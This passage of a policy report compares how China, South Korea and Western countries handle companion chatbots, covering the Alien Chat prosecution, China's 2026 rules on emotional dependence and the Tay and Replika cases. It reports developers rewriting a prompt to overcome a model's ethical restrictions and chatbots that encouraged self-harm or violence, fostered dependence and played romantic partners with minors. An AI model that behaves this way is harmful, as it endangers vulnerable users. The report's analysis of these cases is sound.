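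Tencent's removals of XiaoIce were similarly hard to interpret. An app store can act faster than a regulator, but it doesn't have to publish its reasons, so other developers can only guess what to change.

Apple's new rating standard is also much broader than the Korean commission's. The commission objected to nudity and sexual descriptions, while Apple also asks about romantic content, so an app where users go on chaste dates with a character would need an 18+ rating. Wrtn plans to raise Crack's iPhone rating from 15+ to 18+, though this won't restrict who can open the website. Its Japanese app already has an adult rating.

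### The Alien Chat prosecution

Alien Chat was a Chinese app that offered young people intimacy and emotional support. Its makers began developing it in May 2023, connected it to a language model from outside China and put it in app stores the following month. They promoted it by ranking popular characters and rewarding the users who wrote them. After a user reported the app, police arrested two of its makers in April 2024 and the service closed. By then it had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000).

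The main evidence was a random sample of 150 paying users and 12,495 of their chats. Police appraisers classified 3,618 of the chats, or 29 percent, as obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users, according to Yangtse Evening Post's report on the appeal ruling (2026).

The sample shows that sexual conversation was normal among paying customers. It provides little evidence about the 92,000 people who hadn't paid, and it doesn't show whether the user or the character started the sexual conversation. The court relied on the system prompt to settle that question. It found that the developers had repeatedly rewritten their instructions to overcome the model's ethical restrictions, and that the model would not have kept producing obscene text without those changes.

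In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and the other to a year and a half. They appealed to the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court, which heard the case on January 14, 2026, adjourned it to consider bringing in technical experts, and held a second hearing on May 21. In its final ruling on December 3, the court kept the sentences but changed the name of the crime.

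The authorities had disagreed about that name from the start. Beijing News's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026) traces the changes for the main defendant:

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open a case on the app | Illegal use of an information network |
| Police detain the defendant | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit; illegal use of an information network |
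| Police send the case to prosecutors | Producing obscene material for profit; illegal use of an information network |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating obscene material for profit |
| District court convicts | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Appeal court rules | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit |

China's Criminal Law covers producing and disseminating obscene material in the same article, with the same range of penalties, which helps to explain why the sentences didn't change. But producing requires that the defendants made the material, while disseminating requires that it spread to somebody.

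### Is a private conversation a publication?

"The chats were not shared publicly," the main defendant's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, told the South China Morning Post in *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). He said users had steered the conversations themselves, and asked how this had harmed them.

The district court agreed that the chats lacked the features of dissemination but held that they had still done serious harm to society, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. That is presumably why it convicted the defendants of producing the material, although prosecutors had charged them with disseminating it.

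Two other lawyers interviewed for *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) thought privacy was the wrong way to look at the app. Xu Hao of Beijing Jingsh Law Firm said the chats might look private, but the models and platforms behind them were public. Zhu Wei of the China University of Political Science and Law argued that sexual talk stops being a private matter when an uncontrolled platform amplifies it for profit.

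The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Zhou's argument is about the individual text, while Xu and Zhu object to the service. Each conversation had one reader, who had asked for it, and nobody could come across it by accident. In that respect it resembles a private fantasy more than a magazine. But Alien Chat offered such conversations to anyone who paid.

That makes "producing" an easier charge to justify than "disseminating". A company that sells sexual stories to order produces them even if each has only one reader. To call the sale dissemination, a court has to count sending a text to the person who requested it, or treat thousands of separate private chats as one act of distribution. The appeal court must have accepted one of these arguments or a similar one when it added "disseminating". Its reasons will matter to every company that runs a companion app in China,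 but the press reports of December 3 do not include them.

The number of readers can still affect the sentence. In October 2026, Legal Daily learned of a second case, in which a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, had jailed six people for building a sexual chatbot that also made images. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) quotes the judge, 诸张琳, as saying that courts should distinguish public distribution from closed conversations, and bulk generation from generation on request. The judge also said courts should make some allowance for AI's ability to inflate the number of items. That is sensible, because a person can reach a threshold based on the number of obscene items much faster when a program writes one every few seconds.

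### Who is the author?

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that developers only provide a tool and at most "help users" generate pornography. If the users aren't charged, he said, holding the developers responsible is questionable.

In the Yuyao case, Zhu Zhanglin (诸张琳) gave the best answer to the question of who produces a chatbot's obscene output. In criminal law, to "produce" obscene material means to express ideas or feelings in it by conceiving, designing or arranging it. Users chose a character and typed instructions, but they did so within a framework the defendants had built. Because the defendants had real control over the output, the judge treated them as its producers even though users' messages triggered it.

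This reasoning is most convincing when a developer has changed a model so that it produces sexual content, and would be much less convincing against a company whose ordinary safeguards had failed once. Zhou argued that Alien Chat was closer to the second case. He said his client had changed the prompt to make the characters livelier and more responsive to users' emotions, and that foreign models at the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway.

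Zhou also asked for an experiment to see whether the same prompts would *necessarily* produce pornography. That sets the bar too high. A prompt can be a major cause even if most replies remain harmless. A better test would run the same user messages with and without the developers' changes and compare the share of obscene chats, $p_1$ with the changes and $p_0$ without. The difference,

$$p_1 - p_0,$$

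estimates what the changes contributed. The police sample suggests a $p_1$ of about 29 percent for paying customers, but no comparable $p_0$ is known. If the unaltered model would have produced 1 percent, the developers did most of the work. If it would have produced 25 percent, Zhou had a point about the cause, though his client would still have chosen to sell the result.

Users may contribute more than the Yuyao court acknowledged. For *AI「崽崽」與「捏人」實踐*, Pan and Mou (2026) spent a year observing people who use Chinese social chatbots. These users create a character and then reshape it through many conversations. They call this "moulding a person", after the goddess Nüwa, who made people out of clay. They put a great deal of emotional work into it, which Pan and Mou say companies exploit to train their models, keep users and hide the products' defects.

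This supports Yan's view that users are authors too. But that doesn't mean the company is only a helper, since it chooses the model, writes the instructions that every character shares and takes the money. A text can have two authors, and the law may have good reasons to punish only the one who sells it.

Others could also be responsible, since a different user may have written the character and a different company may have trained the model. Zhou complained that it was a lot to ask of a start-up that hadn't developed the underlying model. 董 and 汪 suggest separating the duties of direct and indirect providers of human-like services, which could help settle such disputes before they reach a criminal court.

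### An age limit and a crime

South Korea's proceedings against Zeta and Crack are administrative, and the commission is deciding only what teenagers may see. Scatter Lab can still offer its Unlimited Mode to verified adults. In China, the court did not need to find that any of Alien Chat's users was a minor, because selling obscene material to adults is also a crime. A Chinese company that copied Unlimited Mode would run a serious risk of prosecution, even with perfect age checks.

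The Chinese authorities also had a regulatory basis for holding the developers responsible. Rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, two months after Alien Chat's launch. The court found that the defendants knew about the rules but had not carried out a security assessment or filed with the authorities. The 2026 Measures have since added duties for companion services and banned virtual partners for minors.

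The two systems agree that approving a character in advance is not enough. Alien Chat reviewed only characters' backgrounds, and the district court faulted its developers for not checking what users and the model wrote. The Korean commission asked for the same two checks in October 2026.

South Korea and China differ most in how they treat companies that break their rules on sexual content. A Korean company receives a notice and can respond before the commission decides. This is fairer to a developer who makes an honest mistake, but it is slow, and Zeta gained more than 200,000 teenage users between January and August while complaints were pending. In China, the arrests shut down Alien Chat immediately, long before any court had decided whether a private chat could count as obscene material. Zhou thought the authorities should have started with a warning or an order to fix the app. After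 the arrests, other Chinese developers expanded their lists of sensitive words and invited users to test their filters.

In the United States, families have taken a third route and sued companies such as Character.AI. Korea's bills would move its system closer to prevention by requiring age checks and a guardian's consent before a minor starts chatting. But these checks apply only to the user, so an adult who passes them could still start a sexual conversation with a character set as a minor.

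## Emotional dependence and China's 2026 rules

Age checks like those proposed in South Korea would not help a 40-year-old who can't get through an evening without talking to a chatbot. China's 2026 Measures forbid companies to make users of any age emotionally dependent on a human-like service, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure dependence or shown what causes it.

### Heavy use, attachment and dependence

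People are emotionally dependent on a chatbot if they need it to cope with their feelings and struggle to do without it, even when using it means losing something else they value. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), dependent people often turned to a companion more and more for support, reassurance or help with personal difficulties.

Heavy use, measured in hours, is different from emotional dependence. A student might role-play a pirate adventure for three hours a day all summer and forget about it in September. Someone who writes to a companion for only ten minutes a night but lies awake if the server is down would be more dependent, yet a timer would flag only the student.

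Attachment is a separate concept. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) draws on attachment theory, which holds that people become attached to a partner they see as safe and reliable. A chatbot is easy to see this way because it is available at any hour, costs little or nothing, and never seems annoyed at hearing the same worry again. Such attachment may be harmless, and a dependent user may be better off than before. Ming Xuan, who credited XiaoIce with saving his life, might have been both dependent and better off.

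Some companions seem to encourage dependence. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions often expressed needs, which made them feel responsible for the companions' emotional well-being. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. When another woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how much it meant to her. A friend might say the same, but a companion that took the user's side in every family quarrel could gradually distance the user from their family.

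### What the studies can show about cause

The study closest to the products in this history used Luda. In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 176 Korean university students chat with it for four weeks. On average, the students were less lonely after two weeks and less socially anxious after four.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that Luda caused the improvement. Exams may have ended, or the students may have signed up during a bad week and then recovered, as people tend to. With a similar group that didn't use Luda, the researchers could have estimated its effect as

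$$(\bar{Y}^{\,\text{Luda}}_{4} - \bar{Y}^{\,\text{Luda}}_{0}) - (\bar{Y}^{\,\text{none}}_{4} - \bar{Y}^{\,\text{none}}_{0}),$$

where $\bar{Y}_0$ and $\bar{Y}_4$ are a group's average loneliness at the start and after four weeks. The subtraction removes whatever happened to both groups. Four weeks is also a short time in which to become dependent on anything.

The most quoted Chinese figure comes from a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60 percent had used AI, and more than 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The 20 percent is about 1,700 children if it refers to everyone surveyed, but closer to 1,000, or 12 percent of the total, if it refers only to those who had used AI.

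A 13-year-old may tick such a box after a bad day at school, so the answers may not reflect a settled preference. If they did, either number would be worrying. The survey also can't show whether AI draws children away from people or children who already find people difficult prefer AI.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study of older people in Guangzhou, provides the best evidence that using AI for company differs from depending on it. People who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was larger among people with fewer human connections. But among the users, those who depended on it more were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how often they used it.

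So how often someone uses a companion may be a poor guide to whether it is doing harm. But the researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether dependence makes people lonely or loneliness makes them dependent. They also did not draw a random sample, and their measure of dependence was new and needs further testing.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* provides slightly better evidence of causation because it surveyed the same students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety at the next survey, and social anxiety predicted more loneliness. One interpretation is that chatbots comfort students in the short term but make it harder for them to face people later.

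Knowing which came first helps, but it doesn't rule out a third factor, such as shyness. Shy students may both like chatbots and grow more anxious as the term goes on. The researchers tried a stricter model that separates lasting differences between students from changes within each student, but it did not produce a stable solution.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between using an AI companion and well-being was strongest among very lonely people. It also cites research connecting intensive companion use and weak human support with lower well-being. The people with the most to gain from a companion may therefore be most at risk from it. This complicates rule-making, because a company can't protect lonely users simply by turning them away.

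Young Chinese women interviewed for *The Real Her?* (2025) valued a customisable companion that was always available, but worried about relying on it too much. Interviews like these are good at explaining why people keep using these chatbots, but can't show how many users are harmed.

None of this research compares people who were randomly given a companion chatbot with people who weren't. It supports warnings and further study better than it supports any particular limit on hours of use.

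### Losing a companion

Dependence is easiest to see when a companion's behavior changes. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* complained to an AI companion, "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you." XiaoIce's users had objected similarly when its developers tightened the filters.

Many more people faced this at once in July 2026, when ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would remove user-made characters from their assistants, Doubao and Qwen. Users wrote that they had talked with their characters so much and were heartbroken, 冯 (2026) reported in *拟人化互动服务之变*. Others protested at losing their chat histories, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*.

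A chatbot character depends partly on the app's language model and filters, so saving the chats may not preserve it. A user who moves the character's description and chat history to another app may find that it recalls their past conversations but talks differently.

People also grieve for things that were good for them, so not all of this grief is proof of dependence. Comments under an announcement come from those who care most, so they don't show how common the distress was or how long it lasted. They are still evidence that withdrawing a service can hurt people, and a regulator should consider that harm when judging a rule.

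### From the draft to the final rules

China already limits how long minors may play video games and requires mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode". Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe the companion rules as the first use of these methods on AI. Chinese policy discussions often cited the suicide of a Florida teenager who had grown attached to a character on Character.AI.

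In June 2025 China National Radio reported that a chat app in China had sent a ten-year-old girl sexual messages and encouraged her to harm herself, after she had told it her age. 宋 and 温 (2026) mention the report in *AI拟人化新规正式落地*.

The CAC published a draft on December 27, 2025 and took comments until January 25. The draft already contained the two-hour reminder and the user thresholds for safety assessments, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) shows. Much else changed by April:

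| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Those that simulate human traits and interact emotionally | Only those whose emotional interaction is ongoing |
| A user clearly mentions self-harm | A person takes over the conversation | The company steps in, for example by offering help, and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Emergency contacts | Minors and older people must name one | Companies ask all users for necessary details, such as a guardian or emergency contact |
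| Minors | Guardian's permission for companionship services | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other human-like services under 14 |
| What guardians can see | Summaries of chat records | An overview of the child's use |
| Older people | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance, risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for any of it | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |

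The draft's wording could have covered almost any chatbot that responded kindly to bad news. Adding the word "ongoing" removed this uncertainty, the greatest one for makers of general assistants.

The change on training data mattered a great deal to companies, nearly all of which use conversations with users to improve their models. Singer and Sheehan had predicted in February that this clause would be softened. It is still awkward for companion apps because their users share so much sensitive information. A company may train on "I had soup for lunch" but needs the user's separate consent to train on "I've stopped taking my antidepressants," so it has to scan both messages to tell them apart.

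Dropping the takeover by a human was probably wise. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, had pointed out that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly appeared in a conversation the user believed was private. Human takeovers would also have been very hard to staff.

The final text is looser than the draft for older people. It no longer forbids chatbots from imitating the user's relatives, so a widow may talk to a simulation of her late husband. Some Chinese users had already recreated dead relatives with customised voices. The text also encourages companionship services for the elderly.

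### What companies may not aim for

Article 8 bans inducing dependence, and the ban has two parts. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of all 32 articles describes them as catering excessively to users so as to induce emotional dependence or addiction, *and* damaging their real relationships. If an authority has to show both, a company could argue that a user had no relationships left to damage, which would leave the loneliest users with the least protection.

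Article 10 partly closes that gap by prohibiting companies from making it a goal of their services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company is unlikely to write down such a goal. XiaoIce's team aimed for more conversation turns per session, and a company could do the same today while sincerely saying that it only wants good conversations. An inspector would have to examine what the company tests and rewards, as well as its mission statement.

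The Measures also forbid emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. A character that says it will be sad unless the user buys it a gift would be a fairly clear example. A monthly subscription with a sad farewell message would be harder to judge.

### A bad evening under the rules

Suppose Lan, who is 34 and has just separated from her husband, uses a companion app to talk to a character called Shen. When she registered, she gave her age and named her sister as her emergency contact. The app has told her that Shen is an AI.

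Lan starts chatting at nine in the evening, so at eleven the app must remind her, in the chat or in a pop-up, to watch how long she has been using it. Article 18 requires this reminder for all users after every two hours of continuous use, although Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) both present it as a measure for users who seem dependent. California's companion law sets the interval at three hours. Article 18 doesn't specify how long a break must be before the two hours start again. Lan can dismiss the reminder and keep chatting, whereas the three-hour limits that Zeta and Crack have planned would stop a Korean teenager from continuing.

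If the company has noticed signs that Lan is becoming dependent, it must also remind her prominently that an AI wrote what she is reading. Liu Xiaochun of the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thinks such reminders help people who confuse virtual feelings with real relationships. But Lan may not be confused. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt sad because she was confiding in an AI and seemed to have nobody else. Reminding such a user that she is talking to an AI would give her no new information and might make her feel worse.

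At half past eleven Lan writes that she can't stop crying and that everything is ruined. If the company recognises this as extreme emotion, the app must promptly reply with something to calm her and encourage her to seek help. Shen can do this in character, and the company doesn't have to call her sister at this stage.

Then she writes that she doesn't see the point of tomorrow. This is the hardest moment for the company, because it must alert a contact when a user *clearly* shows a threat to life or health, such as an intention to kill herself. Lan could be in despair or exhausted. If Shen asks her directly and she says she means to end her life, the company must intervene with practical help and contact her sister without delay. It has the same duty if she is losing a lot of money, for instance to a swindler.

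Her sister may come round and sit with her. But if Lan had named her husband as her contact when she registered, and then forgotten, the message would go to him. The Measures don't address cases where the contact is part of the problem.

If Lan types that she is leaving, Article 19 forbids the company to obstruct her by continuing the conversation, so Shen can't plead with her to stay. The company must still contact her sister if Lan is in danger, even after she leaves.

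The next morning, Lan can copy or delete the whole conversation. The company must protect it with measures such as encryption and can't pass it to a third party unless she agrees or a law provides otherwise. The company also needs her separate consent before training a model on the sensitive parts.

If Lan had been 16, the app could not have offered her Shen as a boyfriend. It could have offered her a tutor or a friend, in a minor mode with time limits and controls for her guardian. If she had been under 14, she would have needed a guardian's consent to use even those.

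### Assessments and fines

A company of any size must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a human-like service or adds such features to an existing one. It must also do so when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers, among other things, how the company recognises users in extreme situations, how long people use the service and how old they are. Provincial officials review the reports every year and may inspect a company on site.

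Other laws determine most penalties. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, order changes and require the company to stop registering new users. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (roughly $15,000 to $30,000) if a breach has endangered people's lives or health and caused actual harm.

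The maximum fine is small for a successful app. One companion app charges 25 yuan a month for membership, so 8,000 subscribers would cover the fine in a month. The power to stop a service is a greater threat, because closing the service or losing its place in the app stores would cost a company far more.

### Why the large platforms withdrew

Tencent removed the custom characters from its assistant Yuanbao on June 30. On July 3, Doubao announced that its custom characters would go offline on July 15. The next day, Qwen said it would disable human-like and user-made characters on July 10 and its other agents by July 15. In these apps, an agent is a named assistant or character set up by a user or the company.

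The shutdown did not fully match the notices. *告别“赛博恋人”？* (程, 2026) reports that recommended agents in both apps still opened on the afternoon of July 15, though Doubao no longer let users create one. By evening, Doubao's agent tab was gone.

No official is known to have ordered the withdrawals, and Doubao's notice mentioned only product adjustments. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 that the companies feared high compliance costs and could not tell where the risks began. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law told 冯 that an agent offered as a tool might gain "emotional memory" features without the user's knowledge and gradually become a companion, which would break the rules. Zhang added that platforms and their users had made so many agents that a company could hardly check each one, so it was safer to close access to them.

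Tian Feng, who heads an AI research institute, noted that the largest platforms were turning to paid office tools and had little reason to carry the legal risk of hosting millions of characters. The Measures presumably gave these platforms a reason to drop the characters, which earned them little.

Qwen's users had six days' notice before they lost the characters they had made, including the settings and old conversations. Doubao gave 12 days' notice, kept the data available until October 15 and offered to move it to Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app. Article 20 requires only advance notice when a service ends, or a prompt announcement if notice is impossible. It sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require companies to let users take their characters elsewhere.

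Sixth Tone reports that many users moved from Doubao and Qwen to other chatbots, which began to require identity checks. As a result, some people who had confided in a general assistant now confide in an app built for companionship, where the front page may be full of handsome characters. This may not be an improvement for users at risk of dependence.

### One month later

In August, Beijing News tested eight companion apps and described the results in *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026). Two required an identity check before opening their adult mode, but neither compared the user's face with the identity document. The other six showed a notice about minors that the reporter could dismiss with one tap. One app didn't let users enter an age below 18.

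A pupil in her last year of middle school, whom the article calls Zhou Qi, had been using one of the apps for two years and nine months. She had three adult accounts and one for minors. When the app required identity checks, she used her parents' and sister's documents without their knowledge. She chatted for two or three hours on school days and at least five in the holidays, and had spent nearly 300 yuan on monthly passes. She said that she had become emotionally dependent and that it was hard to find a friend or partner in real life who understood her so well.

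The ban on virtual partners achieves little if a child can borrow an adult's identity card, as Zhou shows. A face check would make this harder, but it would also give a companion company a scan of every adult user's face. Minor mode alone would not have solved the problem. In one app's minor mode, a reporter posed as the boyfriend of a character called Ainuo, a "genius inventor". After some show of reluctance, the character played along and called the reporter "husband". The app had changed the stories on its front page but had not stopped the model from playing a romantic partner.

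That app also prompted the reporter three times in 11 exchanges to spend virtual money, once the equivalent of 3.50 yuan to look at cards in the character's "secret space". The same minor mode limited use to two hours a day and closed at 10 p.m. A child who kept to both limits could still meet a simulated girlfriend and be prompted to buy things.

Adults, by contrast, complained that characters they knew well had started to answer with lines such as "waiting for your reaction" or "looks at you in silence". Some users suspected that the apps had made the basic characters duller to sell better ones. One app offered a "heartbeat mode" with more romantic tension, which was free five times a day and then had a small charge per message.

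Both the rules and the companies' need for money could explain this, since strict filters make characters evasive and cheaper models make them dull. Zhou Qi said that her app had been getting worse since the second half of 2025, well before the Measures took effect, so the rules can't be the whole cause. People in the industry told Beijing News that the difficulty of complying had added to the problems of an already unhealthy business model.

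On July 15, 程 found 344 complaints about AI agents on a consumer website. In one, a self-described minor said they had paid for a companion whose romantic features were then restricted without notice, and that they had nobody to contact. The law requires companies to restrict these features for minors, but this company did so only after accepting payment.

### What the authorities enforced

Officials began acting before July. After a newspaper tested several companion apps in April and May, the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district had EchoMe removed from app stores for changes, and it was still missing in late July. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service on May 21. When the newspaper tried MoMood again on July 14, users under 18 had to provide a guardian's details and could choose only characters for practicing languages or managing their emotions.

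Zhumengdao introduced identity checks for adults. The Shanghai regulator had summoned its operator in June 2025 over vulgar content that harmed minors. Tian said a campaign in Shanghai had removed 14,000 agents. On July 20, five days after the Measures took effect, the CAC announced a national campaign whose targets included AI characters with unhealthy personas and suggestive replies.

Reports from the summer describe removals and orders to make changes rather than fines, almost all over sexual content and age checks. An inspector can see a half-dressed character on a front page in seconds, but would need months of one person's conversations to see dependence. The ban on making people dependent, which is the new part of the Measures, therefore has the least visible enforcement.

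### Can anyone tell who is dependent?

Zhang Linghan considers the lack of thresholds the greatest difficulty in applying the Measures. The Measures don't define dependence or set a numerical standard for deciding when a company has induced it or when a user's distress calls for a human response. Xue similarly complains that people understand the word "emotional" in different ways.

China usually fills such gaps with technical standards. The CAC's standards committee, TC260, had called for proposals for a standard while the Measures were still a draft. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee, suggested that an exchange should count as emotional interaction if it shows at least two of three signs: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it writes in a structured empathetic style.

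Hong's test would have suited XiaoIce, which had a separate module for emotions that an inspector could have examined. A modern language model detects sadness in the same process that generates the reply, so there may be no separate module to inspect. A general assistant that responds to "I failed my exam" with sympathy would probably meet two of the three conditions. Only the word "ongoing" could then exclude it from the rules, and the test doesn't measure duration.

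张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, argues that sorting products by type is the weak point, because people also become dependent on general chatbots. She cites a review of 71 news reports on generative chatbots that found 36 cases of mental health crisis. News reports select the worst cases, so the review can't show how common such crises are, but her argument depends only on their happening outside companion apps. A person who confides in a general assistant every night has the same problem as Lan but may not have the same protections.

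The defence is that a rule needs some threshold, since requiring an emergency contact from everyone who wants help with a spreadsheet would be absurd. 董 and 汪 propose a narrower improvement, which is for the law to identify vulnerable people by their mental state as well as their age, the only criterion it uses now. That would help Lan, who is neither a child nor old, but it would also require a company to know even more about her.

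### Watching for a crisis

Software has to read what Lan writes to Shen to detect that she is in danger. The Measures require companies to look for risks while protecting privacy, but don't specify how to do both. People say things to a companion because they think nobody else is listening. If they expect the app to call their family, some will stop mentioning the thoughts the rule is meant to detect.

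False alarms make this worse, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose that on a given day 100 of an app's one million users are in serious danger. Its detector finds 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the others, which is about 1,000 people. The share of alarms that are real would be

$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%.$$

In this invented example, 11 out of every 12 calls to family members would be false alarms. A stricter detector would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real crises.

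Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University recommends a graded response, in which the chatbot offers support when the risk is general and alerts a contact only in more serious cases. The final Measures roughly follow this pattern. Asking the user a direct question before calling anyone would prevent many false alarms. For someone in Lan's position, one unwanted call to her sister is a minor harm compared with nobody knowing she is at risk. Monitoring for mild dependence is much harder to justify, because the harm is uncertain and the company has to record someone's moods for weeks to detect it.

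### The comfort that goes missing

If companion chatbots ease loneliness, rules that make them duller or drive them off the market harm the people the rules are meant to protect. The Guangzhou and Japanese findings give this objection some weight, since the benefit seemed greatest for people with the least company. A disabled man in a small town who loses his chatbot won't necessarily find human company to replace it.

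The Measures don't ban companions for adults. They expressly encourage companionship for older people and support for groups with special needs, and the platforms themselves decided to leave. Chen Liang of Southwest University of Political Science and Law expects companies to stop pursuing maximum engagement and look for healthier kinds of interaction. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) quotes Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, who says that more detailed supervision and standards still have to follow.

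But the regulators are partly responsible for the withdrawals. Companies with other sources of income have good reason to leave when a duty is costly and vague, and several left within days of each other. Clearer thresholds would have helped. A minimum notice period and a right for users to export their characters along with their chats would also have helped, without weakening the protection against dependence.

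The Measures require companies to report users' ages and how long they use the services, but the listed items don't include whether users become lonelier or see less of their friends. That data would settle part of the argument. A large app could collect it by following volunteers for a year and randomly giving some of them a version that often encourages them to contact people they know. If that group ended up less lonely than the others, regulators would have a design to recommend. The study would also show whether the group moved to another app instead.

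## Culture, law and technology: comparing East Asian and Western cases

Most complaints about Western chatbots have also been made about chatbots in China, Japan and South Korea: racist remarks, misuse of personal data, romance with minors, and users who became too attached. Political speech is the exception, since none of the best-known Western cases began with a chatbot insulting a ruling party. Companies and officials also responded differently. Possible reasons include what people believe about machines, what officials can legally do, who controls the platform, and how the chatbot works.

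### Tay and Zo

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company explained that XiaoIce's popularity with some 40 million people in China had made it wonder whether a similar chatbot would appeal to people in a very different culture. Tay was its first attempt to find out.

When Tay launched, Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data and expected it to get smarter as more people talked to it. Microsoft would also record users' conversations so that Tay could adapt its language to each person.

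Some users told Tay to repeat what they typed, and it did so in public. But Tay also made offensive statements that it hadn't been told to repeat. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they were posted.

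Microsoft apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". It said it had built filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users, but had missed the weakness the attackers exploited. The attack was real, but the weakness wasn't new, since strangers had been putting insults into SimSimi for years and Thai ministers had complained about them in 2012.

Microsoft tried again in the United States that December with Zo, which it first released on the messaging app Kik and kept running until 2019. Zo refused to discuss politics or religion, and changed the subject even when a user mentioned a religion harmlessly. It had much the same kind of filter as XiaoIce, although no American official had asked for one.

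### Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT

Later Western cases focused more on how chatbots affected their users than on what the chatbots said in public. In February 2023 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered the companion app Replika to suspend its service there, citing risks to children. It later fined Replika's developer, Luka, and opened a separate investigation into how the company had trained its model (Insurance Journal, 2025).

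Luka was fined €5 million, about 60 times what Scatter Lab had to pay over Luda. Before the suspension, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data. It said that Replika was not for minors but could not check users' ages, according to *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*, by Moldova's National Center for Personal Data Protection. The age check that Luka added afterwards still had several faults.

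In the United States, families went to court, and one suit against Character.AI concerns J.F., a 17-year-old with autism who began cutting himself, lost 20 pounds and withdrew from his family over six months. His mother found the reason when she searched his phone. One character had brought up self-harm as a way to cope with sadness, and another had suggested that murder could be an acceptable response to his parents' limits on screen time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) cites the case as a reason for stricter rules. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cites another case, in which a Florida teenager died by suicide after a chatbot appeared to encourage it.

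The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025. His parents say that ChatGPT first helped him with homework, then became a substitute for human company and finally his "suicide coach". Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states' attorneys general followed on October 14, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe, particularly for children, when it knew or should have known otherwise. They cite encouragement of delusions, dangerous medical advice, and conversations about suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its age-specific protections.

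These cases look very different from that of Ming Xuan, the young man who credited XiaoIce with saving his life, partly because of who supplied the evidence. Ming told his own story, while lawsuits come from families to whom something terrible has happened, and the plaintiffs choose which messages to include in a complaint. Neither kind of source can show whether American companions are more dangerous than Chinese ones.

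### One company, three countries

Microsoft's XiaoIce, Rinna and Tay come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same company made all three within three years and gave each the persona of a teenage girl.

| | XiaoIce | Rinna | Tay | Zo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | China | Japan | United States | United States |
| Launch | May 2014 | July 2015 | March 2016 | December 2016 |
| First platform | WeChat | LINE | Twitter | Kik |
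| Who could read a reply there | The user or a group | The user or a group | Anyone | The user or a group |
| Main complaint | Spam, then politics | Agreeing with praise of Hitler | Racist tweets | Refusing harmless topics |
| What happened | Tencent removed it three times | It stayed online | Microsoft withdrew it within a day | It ran until 2019 |

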